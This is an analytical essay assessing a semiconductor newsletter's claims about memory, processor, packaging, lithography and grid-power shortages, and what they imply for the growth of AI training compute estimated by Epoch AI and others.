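# Irrational Analysis on chips and AI spending, and what its arguments imply for the growth of AI compute

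## What is Irrational Analysis, and how fast is AI compute growing?

Irrational Analysis is a Substack newsletter about semiconductor engineering and semiconductor stocks. Its pseudonymous author argues that several parts used in AI data centres are scarce or soon will be, and picks stocks accordingly. The posts don't forecast AI compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, and a handful of other groups estimate how fast AI compute is growing. A shortage matters for AI only to the extent that it would change those estimates.

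### The author, the method and the stake

According to *An Introduction*, Irrational Analysis is an engineer in the semiconductor industry who has followed chips since 2011 and keeps the posts free because employers forbid paid side work in their own field. *High Voltage, Low Competence* (May 2026) recounts that the author wanted to design chips but turned to digital signal processing after a very hard undergraduate course in analog circuits. The author is most worth listening to on high-speed data transfer between chips, where that training shows, but claims to be "completely un-qualified to write about" power electronics.

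The author reads what companies publish for engineers. To make one table of power transistors, the author spent over six hours with datasheets. The table uses each vendor's lowest-resistance part, with values read off the charts at a realistic temperature because the headline figures assume 25°C. Other posts report on engineering conferences or conversations with industry contacts. The author claims to give technology roadmaps 90% of the weight in an investment decision and financial results 10%.

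The main claims are these:

- High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip, uses up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte made, and the industry will mostly drop it within seven to ten years.
- An "epic shortage" of processors from the newest manufacturing lines is on its way, according to a post of January 2026.
- Lasers for the optical links inside data centres are short as well.
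- Demand for the high-voltage chips that convert power in data centres will far exceed supply by the second half of 2027.
- The memory boom will end in a bust that takes at least 70% off memory makers' shares, although since May 2026 the author has expected those shares to double or triple first.

The author states in a notice at the top of the posts that they are heavily invested in the semiconductor industry and that all content is based on public information and independent research. The second claim is hard to reconcile with *HBM* (May 2026), in which the author describes seeing the designs of two AI-chip start-ups, Positron and Etched, under non-disclosure agreements. The author then names Positron as the only start-up with a proper answer to the memory bottleneck, a judgment readers cannot check.

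The author reports very strong trading results. A post of 1 January 2026 on the 2025 portfolio is subtitled "283% outperformance of $SMH". SMH is a fund that holds the big semiconductor companies. The author is also unusually frank about errors. In October 2025 the author published a "Partial Mea Culpa" over two wrong calls, on the storage maker Sandisk and the chip designer Marvell. The *2024 Year-End Portfolio and Performance Update* (2024) lists nine mistakes, including a bet against the chip company Astera Labs that led the broker to demand more collateral repeatedly. In the *Q1 2026 Consolidated Holdings and Performance* (2026), the author reported only "barely" meeting the goal of beating SMH by 30%.

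This record is some evidence of how well the author can forecast supply, but less than the percentages suggest. In the second half of 2024, the author's largest account held investments worth on average 2.2 times the author's own capital. At that leverage, holding SMH through a year in which it rose 50% would return about 110% before interest, beating the fund by 60 points without any skill. High profits also don't show how many chips were built. If a memory shortage doubles prices, memory makers' shares will soar whether the world builds half as many AI chips as planned or builds all of them while phone makers go without memory. The record is fair evidence that the author can tell a good part from a bad one, but share prices are a poor test of the number of units and the date that a supply forecast needs.

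### From chips to training compute

Forecasters usually count compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations: single additions or multiplications of the kind that make up nearly all the work of an AI model. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model, and it is a product of four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

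Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest mostly to waiting, for data from memory or for results from other chips. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100 at a common level of numerical precision. Run them at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

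That is a little less than the largest training run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate. That run trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), and used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish these figures, so larger runs have very probably happened since.

The equipment for training runs larger than Grok 4's exists. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated 5 November 2026), the largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. By the same formula, 100 days there would provide about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4.

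Each shortage the newsletter describes reduces one of the four terms. A shortage of memory or processors means fewer chips. Slow links between chips lower utilisation. A late power connection leaves finished chips idle, so they run for less time.

### What the estimates are

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The table compares figures from the scenario's *Compute Forecast* with Epoch AI's.

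| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4× to 6×) | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Compute of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×) | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
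| World AI compute | 2.25× | forecast to December 2027 | AI 2027 |
| Leading company's share of it | 1.5× | forecast to December 2027 | AI 2027 |

The interval in the first row widens as growth compounds. Over four years, training compute grows by a factor of 256 at 4× a year and about 1,300 at 6× a year.

The second row covers quarterly chip sales. These add to installed compute, meaning the combined capacity of all AI chips in service, but the two can grow at different rates. The rates converge if sales grow steadily for long enough, but sales growth has been uneven, and Epoch AI puts it at roughly 6× in 2023, during the rush for Nvidia's H100. As a simplified example, if sales had grown 6× a year until the start of 2024 and 2.5× a year from then on, and no chips were retired, installed compute would have grown 3.9× in 2024 and 2.9× in 2025, and would be growing about 2.6× in 2026. So 2.5×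 a year is a fair figure for installed compute from here on, though too low for the recent past.

AI 2027's forecast that the world total will grow 2.25× a year therefore looks slightly low so far. Its two factors multiply to 3.4× a year for the leading company, or about 40-fold over three years. Growth in the world total accounts for more than half of that increase on a logarithmic scale. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* extends the estimates to 2031 and divides them among world regions, but it draws heavily on AI 2027, so its agreement adds little independent evidence.

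Many discussions of AI compute growth still rely on an August 2024 Epoch AI report on whether scaling could continue to 2030. The report examined limits from electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and communication delays separately, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Its projections were based on company announcements and industry capacity figures, but Epoch AI has since built datasets that track the same quantities over time. One tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits. Another estimates how much wafer capacity, packaging and HBM the main chip designers use, and is the closest available thing to a direct check on the newsletter's claims. Estimates of chip sales and chip ownership followed in 2026. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published that September, covers how much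 compute five leading developers use. Epoch AI's broad conclusion has not changed with the new methods, and it still expects its trends to continue through 2030.

### Spending and compute per dollar

The compute that buyers add in a year equals the dollars they spend on chips times the compute that each dollar buys. Growth rates multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

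With Epoch AI's figures, 2.5 ≈ 1.7 × 1.49. The 1.7 is inferred from the other two numbers and is how fast yearly spending on AI chips must have grown, after inflation, for both to hold. The periods do not match exactly, so the 1.7 could be off by 0.1 or 0.2.

Compute per dollar is the steadier factor over long stretches. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 in constant dollars and performs about 200 times as well. That is a gain of 37 times per dollar, or again 49% a year over nine years. But the gains vary widely from year to year. Performance per dollar barely moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. In a year when it is flat, all the growth in compute has to come from higher spending.

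The figure is also an average over what customers buy, and most of their money goes to Nvidia, whose margins are high. Some custom chips, such as Google's TPU v6e, offer more compute for the same money. A shift towards them would raise compute per dollar without any new technology, while higher memory prices would lower it. By raising prices, a parts shortage can slow the growth of compute even when factories deliver every chip ordered, because the same budget buys fewer chips.

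### Why training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips

Training compute has grown at 5× a year, and installed compute now grows at about half that pace. Spending shows a similar gap. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training a frontier model is rising 3.5× a year, about twice the growth in total spending on chips. Higher utilisation cannot explain this gap for long, since utilisation starts near 40% and cannot exceed 100%. The remaining explanations are longer training runs and a larger share of the world's chips for each run.

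Epoch AI's estimate for run length fills in one of the two:

5 ≈ 2.5 (installed compute) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.43 (larger share)

The last factor is what remains after dividing out the others, and it is calculated from growth rates that cover different periods. The 5× is an average since 2020, while the 2.5× begins in 2024. The squeeze is recent, since chip sales grew sixfold in 2023 and frontier runs could grow 5× that year without taking a larger share. Few developers disclose their training compute, so it is hard to say whether it has kept growing 5× a year since 2024.

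Longer training runs will soon stop helping, because a developer who trains for a very long time ends up with a model built on old chips and methods, and would have done better to start later. Epoch AI estimates that this outweighs the benefit of a longer run after about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Without the factor of 1.4 from longer runs, growth in training compute would drop from 5× a year to about 3.6× if nothing else changed. To stay at 5×, the share of the world's chips used for each frontier run would have to double every year.

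A developer can keep increasing its share of the world's AI compute for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 across research, training and serving customers, and that the five best-resourced developers combined probably used less than half. A company at 12.5% that doubled its share each year would own or rent every AI chip on Earth after three years. The actual limit is lower because rivals are bidding for the same chips. A developer could also move compute from its other work into a single training run, which would let its largest runs keep growing at the same pace for another year or two. AI 2027 predicts the opposite shift, with companies moving compute from the initial bulk training of models and serving customers to generating training data and automating research.

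Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If training compute grows at 5× a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest run of early 2028 would need about 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the entire Hyperion site would take a little over seven months to complete that run, just inside the nine-month limit. A year later, continuing the trend would require five Hyperions, or training spread over several sites at once, which Epoch AI names as one way developers might respond.

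If they cannot keep up, how much would it matter for what the models can do? *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) offers one way to work it out. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability, and the paper assumes that its growth rate moves in proportion to the growth rate of compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

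If compute growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year, its exponential rate falls to 57% of its old value (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 5), and each doubling of the time horizon takes about three quarters longer. The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030 and holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. Milestones that are already close arrive nearly on time, because most of the progress towards them happens while compute is still growing fast. Delays are longer for longer tasks, and for 80% reliability than for 50%. The weak point is the assumption that the time horizon's growth rate is strictly proportional to that of compute. If better training methods keep arriving at their old pace when compute slows, the delays will be shorter.

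## Can enough memory and processor chips be made?

An AI chip, or accelerator, has a processor in the middle and several stacks of HBM beside it. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. TSMC then joins the parts on a thin sheet of silicon wiring, a step known as advanced packaging. The scarcest input sets the total:

accelerators built = the smallest of (processors, HBM ÷ HBM per accelerator, packaging capacity)

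The effects of these shortages therefore can't be added together. Extra HBM doesn't help in a quarter when processors are scarcer, and a forecaster who subtracts for each shortage separately will count the same missing chips twice.

The scarcest input has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, after which TSMC expanded its packaging lines and HBM became the limit. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and packaging capacity but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers print chips. AI companies could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. But they already took nearly all the HBM, so their supply could grow only as fast as memory makers expanded production.

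Epoch AI expects high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to stay in short supply through 2027. Irrational Analysis thinks HBM is the wrong design, and that this is a more fundamental problem than limited factory space.

### The case against HBM

Each time a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), the accelerator has to read the model's parameters, the learned numbers that define it, from memory. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, at one byte each, on an accelerator with eight HBM stacks that each deliver 2 terabytes per second. The chip can read those 100 gigabytes 160 times a second, so a single user gets at most 160 tokens a second, however fast the processor is. The chip can use one read of the parameters to serve many users at once, but it must still read each user's stored conversation separately. Training depends less on memory bandwidth because the chip processes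 thousands of tokens for every read. The exception is reinforcement learning, where the model writes huge numbers of trial answers, so the chip faces the same limit as when it serves users.

All DRAM stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. HBM makers stack eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die that communicates with the processor. They run vertical wires through the layers and connect each die to the next with small metal bumps. The result is a very wide connection. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data pins, and the official standard sets each at 8 gigabits per second:

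2,048 × 8 Gb/s ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 2.0 TB/s

Irrational Analysis first objects to the bumps that connect the stacked dies. Each bump acts as an unwanted capacitor that must charge or drain whenever the signal changes, which blurs the signal, and every added layer adds more bumps. Engineers can see this by sending a pulse into a stack and recording the reflections, which show one spike per layer. The blur matters more at higher speeds because each bit is shorter, lasting 125 picoseconds at 8 gigabits per second and 91 at 11. A memory maker can drive the signal harder, which uses more power and produces more heat, or settle for a lower speed. According to Irrational Analysis, the proper fix is hybrid bonding, which joins the dies' copper contacts directly, without bumps.

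The author also complains about the limited space at the edge of the processor, where its data connections sit. Doubling the sides of a square chip quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge. HBM's connecting circuits fill a lot of that edge and run each wire at 11 gigabits per second at best, while links between processor dies commonly reach 32. Better circuits would free some room, and the chip designer Marvell claims 25% more bandwidth from a custom base die that has them. The author thinks the vertical wires inside the stack prevent a much larger gain. Comparing 11 with 32 is a little unfair, though, because HBM was designed to use many slow wires. Data per millimetre of edge and energy per bit would be fair measures, but the author gives neither for HBM.

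Bandwidth has so far held AI back less than this critique might suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. The agent measure accounts for memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic.

### What happened to HBM4

Nvidia wanted the memory for Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell accelerators, to run at 11 gigabits per second per pin, compared with 8 in the standard. That would raise the bandwidth of each memory stack from 2.0 to 2.8 terabytes per second. According to Irrational Analysis, all three memory makers promised speeds close to Nvidia's target and then failed its tests, some worse than others.

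Irrational Analysis calls bump capacitance the root cause but also describes a second, the base die, which seems to explain more of what happened. Samsung built its base die on one of its own fairly advanced processor lines and had the easiest time. SK Hynix chose an older TSMC process and went through about six redesigns. Micron used a memory process, which is poorly suited to fast circuits, and did worst. All three companies' designs had bumps, so bumps alone don't explain why the results differed. The HBM4 episode is therefore decent evidence that memory makers struggle with high-speed circuit design, and weaker evidence that stacked memory is near a physical limit. Outsiders can't settle the matter by calculation because, as Irrational Analysis acknowledges, the size of the bump effect is a trade secret.

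By March 2026 the situation had improved somewhat. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the makers still found it hard to produce enough good stacks at 11 gigabits, but that SK Hynix and Samsung were making progress and Micron was behind. In late October Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had recently started shipping Rubin, though it had booked no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. So some HBM4 has evidently passed Nvidia's tests, either at 11 gigabits or at a lower speed that Nvidia accepted.

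The usual compute estimates would not reflect slower memory, because forecasters count a chip's peak arithmetic speed, which would stay the same. If Nvidia had accepted 8 gigabits instead of 11, work limited by bandwidth would run 27% slower.

### Replacing HBM with shared pools of ordinary memory

Irrational Analysis's remedy is to move the memory out of the accelerator's package. Shared pools of LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones and laptops, would sit some metres away and connect through optical fibres. The sending chip would transmit a timing signal alongside the data, so the receiver would not need most of the circuitry normally used to recover timing and clean up the signal. Optical switches could reassign memory from one accelerator to another as needs changed, which isn't possible with HBM because each stack is permanently attached to one processor.

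The idea is based on a prototype that Nvidia presented at a chip-design conference in 2026. The author says its links use under 3 picojoules per bit, reach at least 10 metres and carry 0.4 terabits per second in each direction per millimetre of chip edge. The author expects Nvidia to use such memory pools at scale in two to three years, and Broadcom and Marvell to do so in three to five. That would cut HBM volume by 90% from its peak within seven to ten years (between 2033 and 2036).

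The prototype is a long way from replacing HBM. One HBM4 stack at Nvidia's requested speed carries 22.5 terabits per second. At the prototype's density of 0.4 terabits per second per millimetre of chip edge, matching that would take 56 millimetres. The largest chip that standard equipment can print is 26 by 33 millimetres, so its full 118-millimetre perimeter could match about two stacks. Matching eight would take nearly four times the prototype's density and leave no edge for anything else. The author concedes that the density is poor but expects commercial versions to do far better, since much of the prototype's area seems to be used to keep heat from spreading between optical parts.

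Energy is also a problem. One reader complained under the post that it gives no energy per bit for memory other than HBM, which is a serious omission. At 3 picojoules per bit, optical links carrying as much data as eight HBM stacks would use about 540 watts, not counting the memory itself. An entire AI chip now draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

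Delay is less of a worry. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel through a metre of fibre, so a memory pool 10 metres away adds about 100 nanoseconds to each round trip, roughly DRAM's own response time. This hardly matters for reading parameters, because the chip's reads are predictable well in advance and can be requested early. The author allows that a stack of HBM might still be used as a cache for data needed more quickly.

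Replacing HBM would also require chip designers to redesign their memory controllers, and data-centre operators to rework their software and test power and cooling again for every new generation of accelerator. Another reader argued that this work, together with further improvements to HBM, puts a 90% fall 12 to 15 years away. That estimate is no better supported than the author's seven to ten years. On either timetable, HBM will still be the main memory for AI accelerators in 2030, so its supply matters more than its eventual replacement for forecasts up to that date.

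### Would dropping HBM triple the supply of DRAM?

The HBM trade ratio is the number of gigabytes of ordinary DRAM given up to make each gigabyte of HBM. Irrational Analysis puts it at about three. Chiam and colleagues also put it at roughly three and expect it to approach four with HBM4. Irrational Analysis imagines a world in which LPDDR has replaced HBM and "DRAM supply is 3x".

This doesn't follow, because most DRAM isn't HBM. Let *b* be HBM's share of all DRAM bits and *r* the trade ratio. Converting every HBM line to ordinary DRAM removes *b* and adds *r* × *b*, so

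gain in total supply = *b* × (*r* − 1)

Figures from Chiam and colleagues give an estimate of *b*. They calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 27,700 million gigabits of DRAM. By their figures, that is about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80% of HBM demand, so HBM is about 9% of all DRAM demand.

| HBM share of DRAM bits | Trade ratio | HBM share of DRAM wafers | Gain from converting all HBM |
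|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (2026) | 3 | 23% | 18% |
| 9% (2026) | 4 | 28% | 27% |
| 18% (if the share doubles) | 4 | 47% | 54% |

At a ratio of three, total supply would triple only if every DRAM wafer in the world now went to HBM. The gain grows with HBM's share, which is likely to rise. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, a later version of Nvidia's Rubin chip, to carry about four times as much HBM as Rubin.

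On a more charitable reading, AI companies would keep the wafers that now go to HBM and get three times as many gigabytes from them, even though the world total would rise by only a fifth. The threefold increase is the figure that matters for AI compute. It would be a one-off gain, worth about 14 months of growth at 2.5× a year if memory were the only limit, and it assumes that enough LPDDR chips working in parallel can match HBM's bandwidth.

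### What dearer memory does to compute per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of an AI chip at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, with a range of 54% to 73% for the later figure. At 63%, a 50% rise in the price of HBM raises the total component cost by about 32%. How much more buyers pay depends on how much of that increase Nvidia and other designers absorb in their margins.

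Epoch AI reports that Microsoft's $190 billion outlook for capex, which covers spending on data centres and the chips in them, includes about $25 billion for higher component prices. Without the price rises, the same equipment would cost about $165 billion, so each dollar buys about 13% less. The drop is probably larger for computing hardware alone, because capex also pays for buildings.

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, says about 30% of the big technology companies' capex now goes to memory, according to interview notes in 2ooks' *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*. IDC, a market research firm, finds that DRAM prices have risen two- to threefold. If the price of all that memory had doubled, the increase would account for half of the 30%, or 15% of capex. This rough estimate is close to Microsoft's 13%.

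Compute per dollar has been growing at about 49% a year. A 13% loss in one year would cut that year's growth to about 30% (1.49 × 0.87 ≈ 1.30). With spending on chips growing 1.7×, the compute that buyers add would grow about 2.2× instead of 2.5×. The effect may be smaller, since the 49% average probably includes some of the price rises already. Once prices stop rising, growth returns to its old rate, though from a lower base. If prices fall, buyers recover the compute per dollar they lost.

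Prices may well rise again first. HBM used to earn memory makers more than ordinary DRAM, so they had a reason to make it despite the trade ratio. Chiam and colleagues report that ordinary DRAM now earns them as much, and expect that buyers who want more HBM in 2027 will have to pay more than current contract prices.

### Processor wafers and packaging

The author's January 2026 warning of an "epic shortage" of processors has held up well, though many others could see the shortage too. That month, *TSMC's capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung* (van Gerven, 2026) relayed a report that TSMC had told Nvidia and Broadcom it could not make as many chips as they wanted. Customers had already booked all of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity through 2027, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026).

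The pressure comes from several companies moving to the same process at once. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 are all made on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, as are the processors and network chips in the same racks. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

By those two figures, AI companies have less room to take advanced wafers from other buyers than Epoch AI's 12% suggests. In 2025, they seemed able to get about eight times as many wafers this way, but the 12% covers the 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre processes together, and the new chips need the 3-nanometre lines. A rise from 60% to 86% gives AI about 1.4 times as many of those wafers, on top of whatever capacity TSMC adds. Taking all the rest would then multiply AI's supply by only another 1.16. Further growth has to come from new factories or from the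 next process, 2-nanometre, which phone makers are also moving to.

Chip factories are slow to build. TSMC has run short of cleanroom, the dust-free floor space for its machines, and Chiam and colleagues don't expect it to meet demand fully for two years from March 2026. Technology Magazine's *TSMC and the Battle to Cope with Surging AI Chip Demand* reports that TSMC plans to raise its capital spending from $40.9 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026, an increase of 27% to 37%. This follows several years of caution, and most of the spending won't produce wafers until later.

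Weak phone sales could help in the meantime, but they would free far more memory than processor capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin chips if it moved a quarter of its 3-nanometre phone wafers to AI. A 25% fall in consumer shipments would free the 27,700 million gigabits of ordinary DRAM mentioned above. At a trade ratio of three or four, that converts to 6,900 to 9,200 million gigabits of HBM, enough for 3 to 4 million Rubins at 288 gigabytes per chip. The two cases don't match exactly, memory makers would need time and extra equipment to convert the lines, and server makers would also want some of that DRAM. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that processors would replace HBM as the scarcest part if consumer demand fell sharply.

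Packaging looks like the easiest of the three to expand. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's packaging capacity was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Other companies, including Amkor, ASE and Intel, can do similar work. The research firm Omdia disagrees in part. Its July forecast, covered in Power Systems Design's *Omdia* (2026), lists packaging, HBM and processor capacity as bottlenecks until at least 2027. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't make, so it sizes packaging to match its wafer production, and the lines will run nearly full whether or not they limit output.

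Despite all this, shipments are still growing fast. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. The average growth of 2.5× a year since 2024 already reflects shortages, first of packaging and then of HBM, so a forecaster who starts from 2.5× and subtracts something for the HBM shortage counts it twice. A shortage should lower the forecast only if it gets worse than it has been since 2024, which is most likely to happen with processor wafers.

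### How many lithography machines will there be?

Processors and advanced memory also both depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. According to the notes on Patel's interview, ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year and will make about 100 a year by 2030, when about 700 will exist. Supply Side AI, a newsletter, reported in July that ASML would make 84 in 2027, which fits that path. If output rises steadily, the number of machines in existence grows about 20% a year.

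The performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, the number of chips must grow about 1.56× a year for the compute sold to grow 2.5× a year. With 20% more machines each year, AI's share of their output must also grow 1.3× a year. That would raise the share from 12% in 2025 to about 45% in 2030, which is high but possible.

The share of EUV machines needed for AI accelerators depends heavily on how much silicon goes into each accelerator, and designers have been raising performance partly by using more of it. If silicon per accelerator grows 15% a year, the share reaches about 90% in 2030, and the remaining machines would have to cover phones, ordinary servers and memory production. Patel expects EUV machines to become the main bottleneck between 2028 and 2030, which is plausible on these numbers. That shortage would be harder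 to relieve than the current ones because AI companies would have few other buyers left to outbid.

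## Can the chips be powered and connected?

An accelerator adds to AI compute only once it has electricity and fast links to other accelerators. In *High Voltage, Low Competence*, Irrational Analysis argues that grid operators resist AI data centres because the centres' power demand fluctuates sharply as well as being large. The author expects a new kind of transformer to solve this, but also expects a shortage of the transistors inside it by the second half of 2027.

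### Load swings

During training, thousands of accelerators compute in step, pause to exchange results and start again. They draw less power during each pause. The author's example is a site with 100,000 GPUs at 500 watts each, or 50 megawatts in all, where 20,000 of them drop to 200 watts:

20,000 × (500 − 200) W = 6 MW

The site's load falls by 12% and recovers moments later. In the same proportion, a gigawatt of GPUs would swing by 120 megawatts. But GPUs use only about 40% of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so the swing at a one-gigawatt site would be 48 megawatts. That assumes a fifth of the chips pause together. Far more can, and if all of them did, the swing would be 240 megawatts. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply for AI racks, describes a rack whose power falls by 80%. So 120 megawatts is a reasonable middle figure for a one-gigawatt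 site.

Generators must match demand from moment to moment, but they can't follow changes this quick. Regular swings in demand can be worse than a single jump. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) analyses how slow, repeated swings can make a grid's generators oscillate against each other if the timing matches the grid's natural frequency. According to *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), sudden steps can also make generator shafts twist back and forth, which endangers the machines. It is uncertain how often these problems would occur on a real grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reviews the simulation studies and finds that almost all of them use synthetic load profiles or profiles derived from telemetry.

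### Do grid operators turn data centres away for this reason?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, shares the author's concern. In May 2026 it issued its most serious kind of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). In it, NERC asks grid companies to find out how fast each data centre's demand can rise and fall, and whether the site will train AI. Compliance is voluntary. According to the *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC issued the alert because it had observed large load reductions and "significant oscillations" within seconds.

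There is less evidence that projects have been refused outright. *EasyRider* mentions recent projects that failed to win approval because of the instability that training could cause, but it cites only one source and is promoting a remedy.

The worst disturbances so far came from backup equipment. On 22 July 2026 a power line in Northern Virginia failed. The grid's protection isolated the line correctly, but nearby data centres switched to their own generators. Demand on the grid run by PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States, fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, a drop over thirty times as large as the 120-megawatt swing. In another case in the same region, power oscillated about 15 times a second for about two hours. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that the data centre's owner traced this to its uninterruptible power supplies, the units that bridge short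 power cuts.

Connection queues also suggest that delays have causes other than load swings. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, reported at a NERC conference in February 2026 that it had 5,728 megawatts of large loads in operation, 3,058 with permission to switch on and 14,123 with approved planning studies. Three quarters of that capacity had therefore passed at least the study stage but was not yet running. The figures leave out projects without approved studies, so they don't rule out refusals. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* attributes the delays to the backlog of studies that grid operators must complete before anything new connects. The median wait for a new power plant has risen from under 20 months in 2005 to 55. Irrational Analysis is right that operators worry about the type of load, but the size of the loads and slow procedures probably account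 for most of the delay.

### Reactive power

The post also criticises data centres for drawing a lot of reactive power, which it misleadingly describes as extra power needed to push electricity through the grid. On an alternating-current grid, voltage and current both reverse many times a second. If they are out of step, some energy flows to the customer and back in every cycle. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow. The customer doesn't consume this energy, but the wires still have to carry the current.

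Engineers describe the effect with the power factor, the ratio of real power to the total the line must carry, called apparent power. At a power factor of 0.95, a one-gigawatt load needs

1 GW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05 GVA

of line and transformer capacity, where GVA stands for gigavolt-amperes. The current is 5% higher than it would be at a power factor of one, and the heat lost in the wires, which grows with the square of the current, is about 11% higher. Power stations have to generate that extra heat loss but not the whole difference between 1 and 1.05. Reactive power matters more for keeping voltage steady, and PJM adjusted it for that purpose on 22 July. Utilities have long corrected poor power factors with banks of capacitors, so this is a weak reason to buy a new kind of transformer.

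### Solid-state transformers and the cheaper remedies

An ordinary transformer is two coils of wire around an iron core. It changes the voltage and passes every jump in the load on to the grid. A solid-state transformer uses power transistors to change the voltage. One set turns the incoming alternating current into direct current. A second set switches that current on and off thousands of times a second and sends it through a small transformer, and a third delivers the voltage the servers need. Because the first set controls how much current the site draws and when, it can keep current and voltage in phase and raise or lower demand gradually.

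It can't do the last of these without stored energy, a condition the post omits. If the servers stop drawing 120 megawatts for one second while the grid keeps supplying it, the store must absorb 33 kilowatt-hours in that second. That is only about half an electric car's battery, but it must be absorbed quickly, which supercapacitors can do. The author had already seen Bloom Energy, a fuel cell maker, show them for this purpose in 2025 (Irrational Analysis, 2025, *OCP Global Summit 2025*).

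The author's forecast of a transistor shortage rests on a shift in buyers from car makers to data centres. Car makers bought most high-voltage silicon carbide transistors, and could make up for a less efficient part with a bigger battery. Data centres are short of space and pay for every watt lost, so the author thinks they will need the best parts. The author also expects US politics to keep out Chinese suppliers, whose prices are 30% to 40% lower. There are even fewer options for the grid connection, because the only single silicon carbide transistor above 2,000 volts is a 10,000-volt part from the American company Wolfspeed. At the same safety margin, it replaces five 2,000-volt transistors connected in series.

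The post gives no figures for production or demand, and the author was buying shares in Infineon, a leading supplier, at the time. The author also says the industry had overbuilt and was suffering from weak car sales, which suggests that idle factories could fill some of the new orders. Equipment makers also commonly approve two or three suppliers for each part. A shortage is plausible if solid-state transformers take off quickly, but the post gives little support for the 2027 date.

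AI growth doesn't depend on it much, because there are other ways to smooth the load:

- **Software.** *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) tests a program that gives waiting GPUs filler work so that their power stays level. In the author's example this would raise the power used during each pause from 44 to 50 megawatts, or by about 14%. If pauses took up a tenth of the time, the GPUs' energy use would rise by only about 1.2%.
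- **Storage near the chips.** With the *EasyRider* power supply, the grid sees an 80% drop in a rack's power as a gradual change over tens of seconds. The servers' software stays the same.
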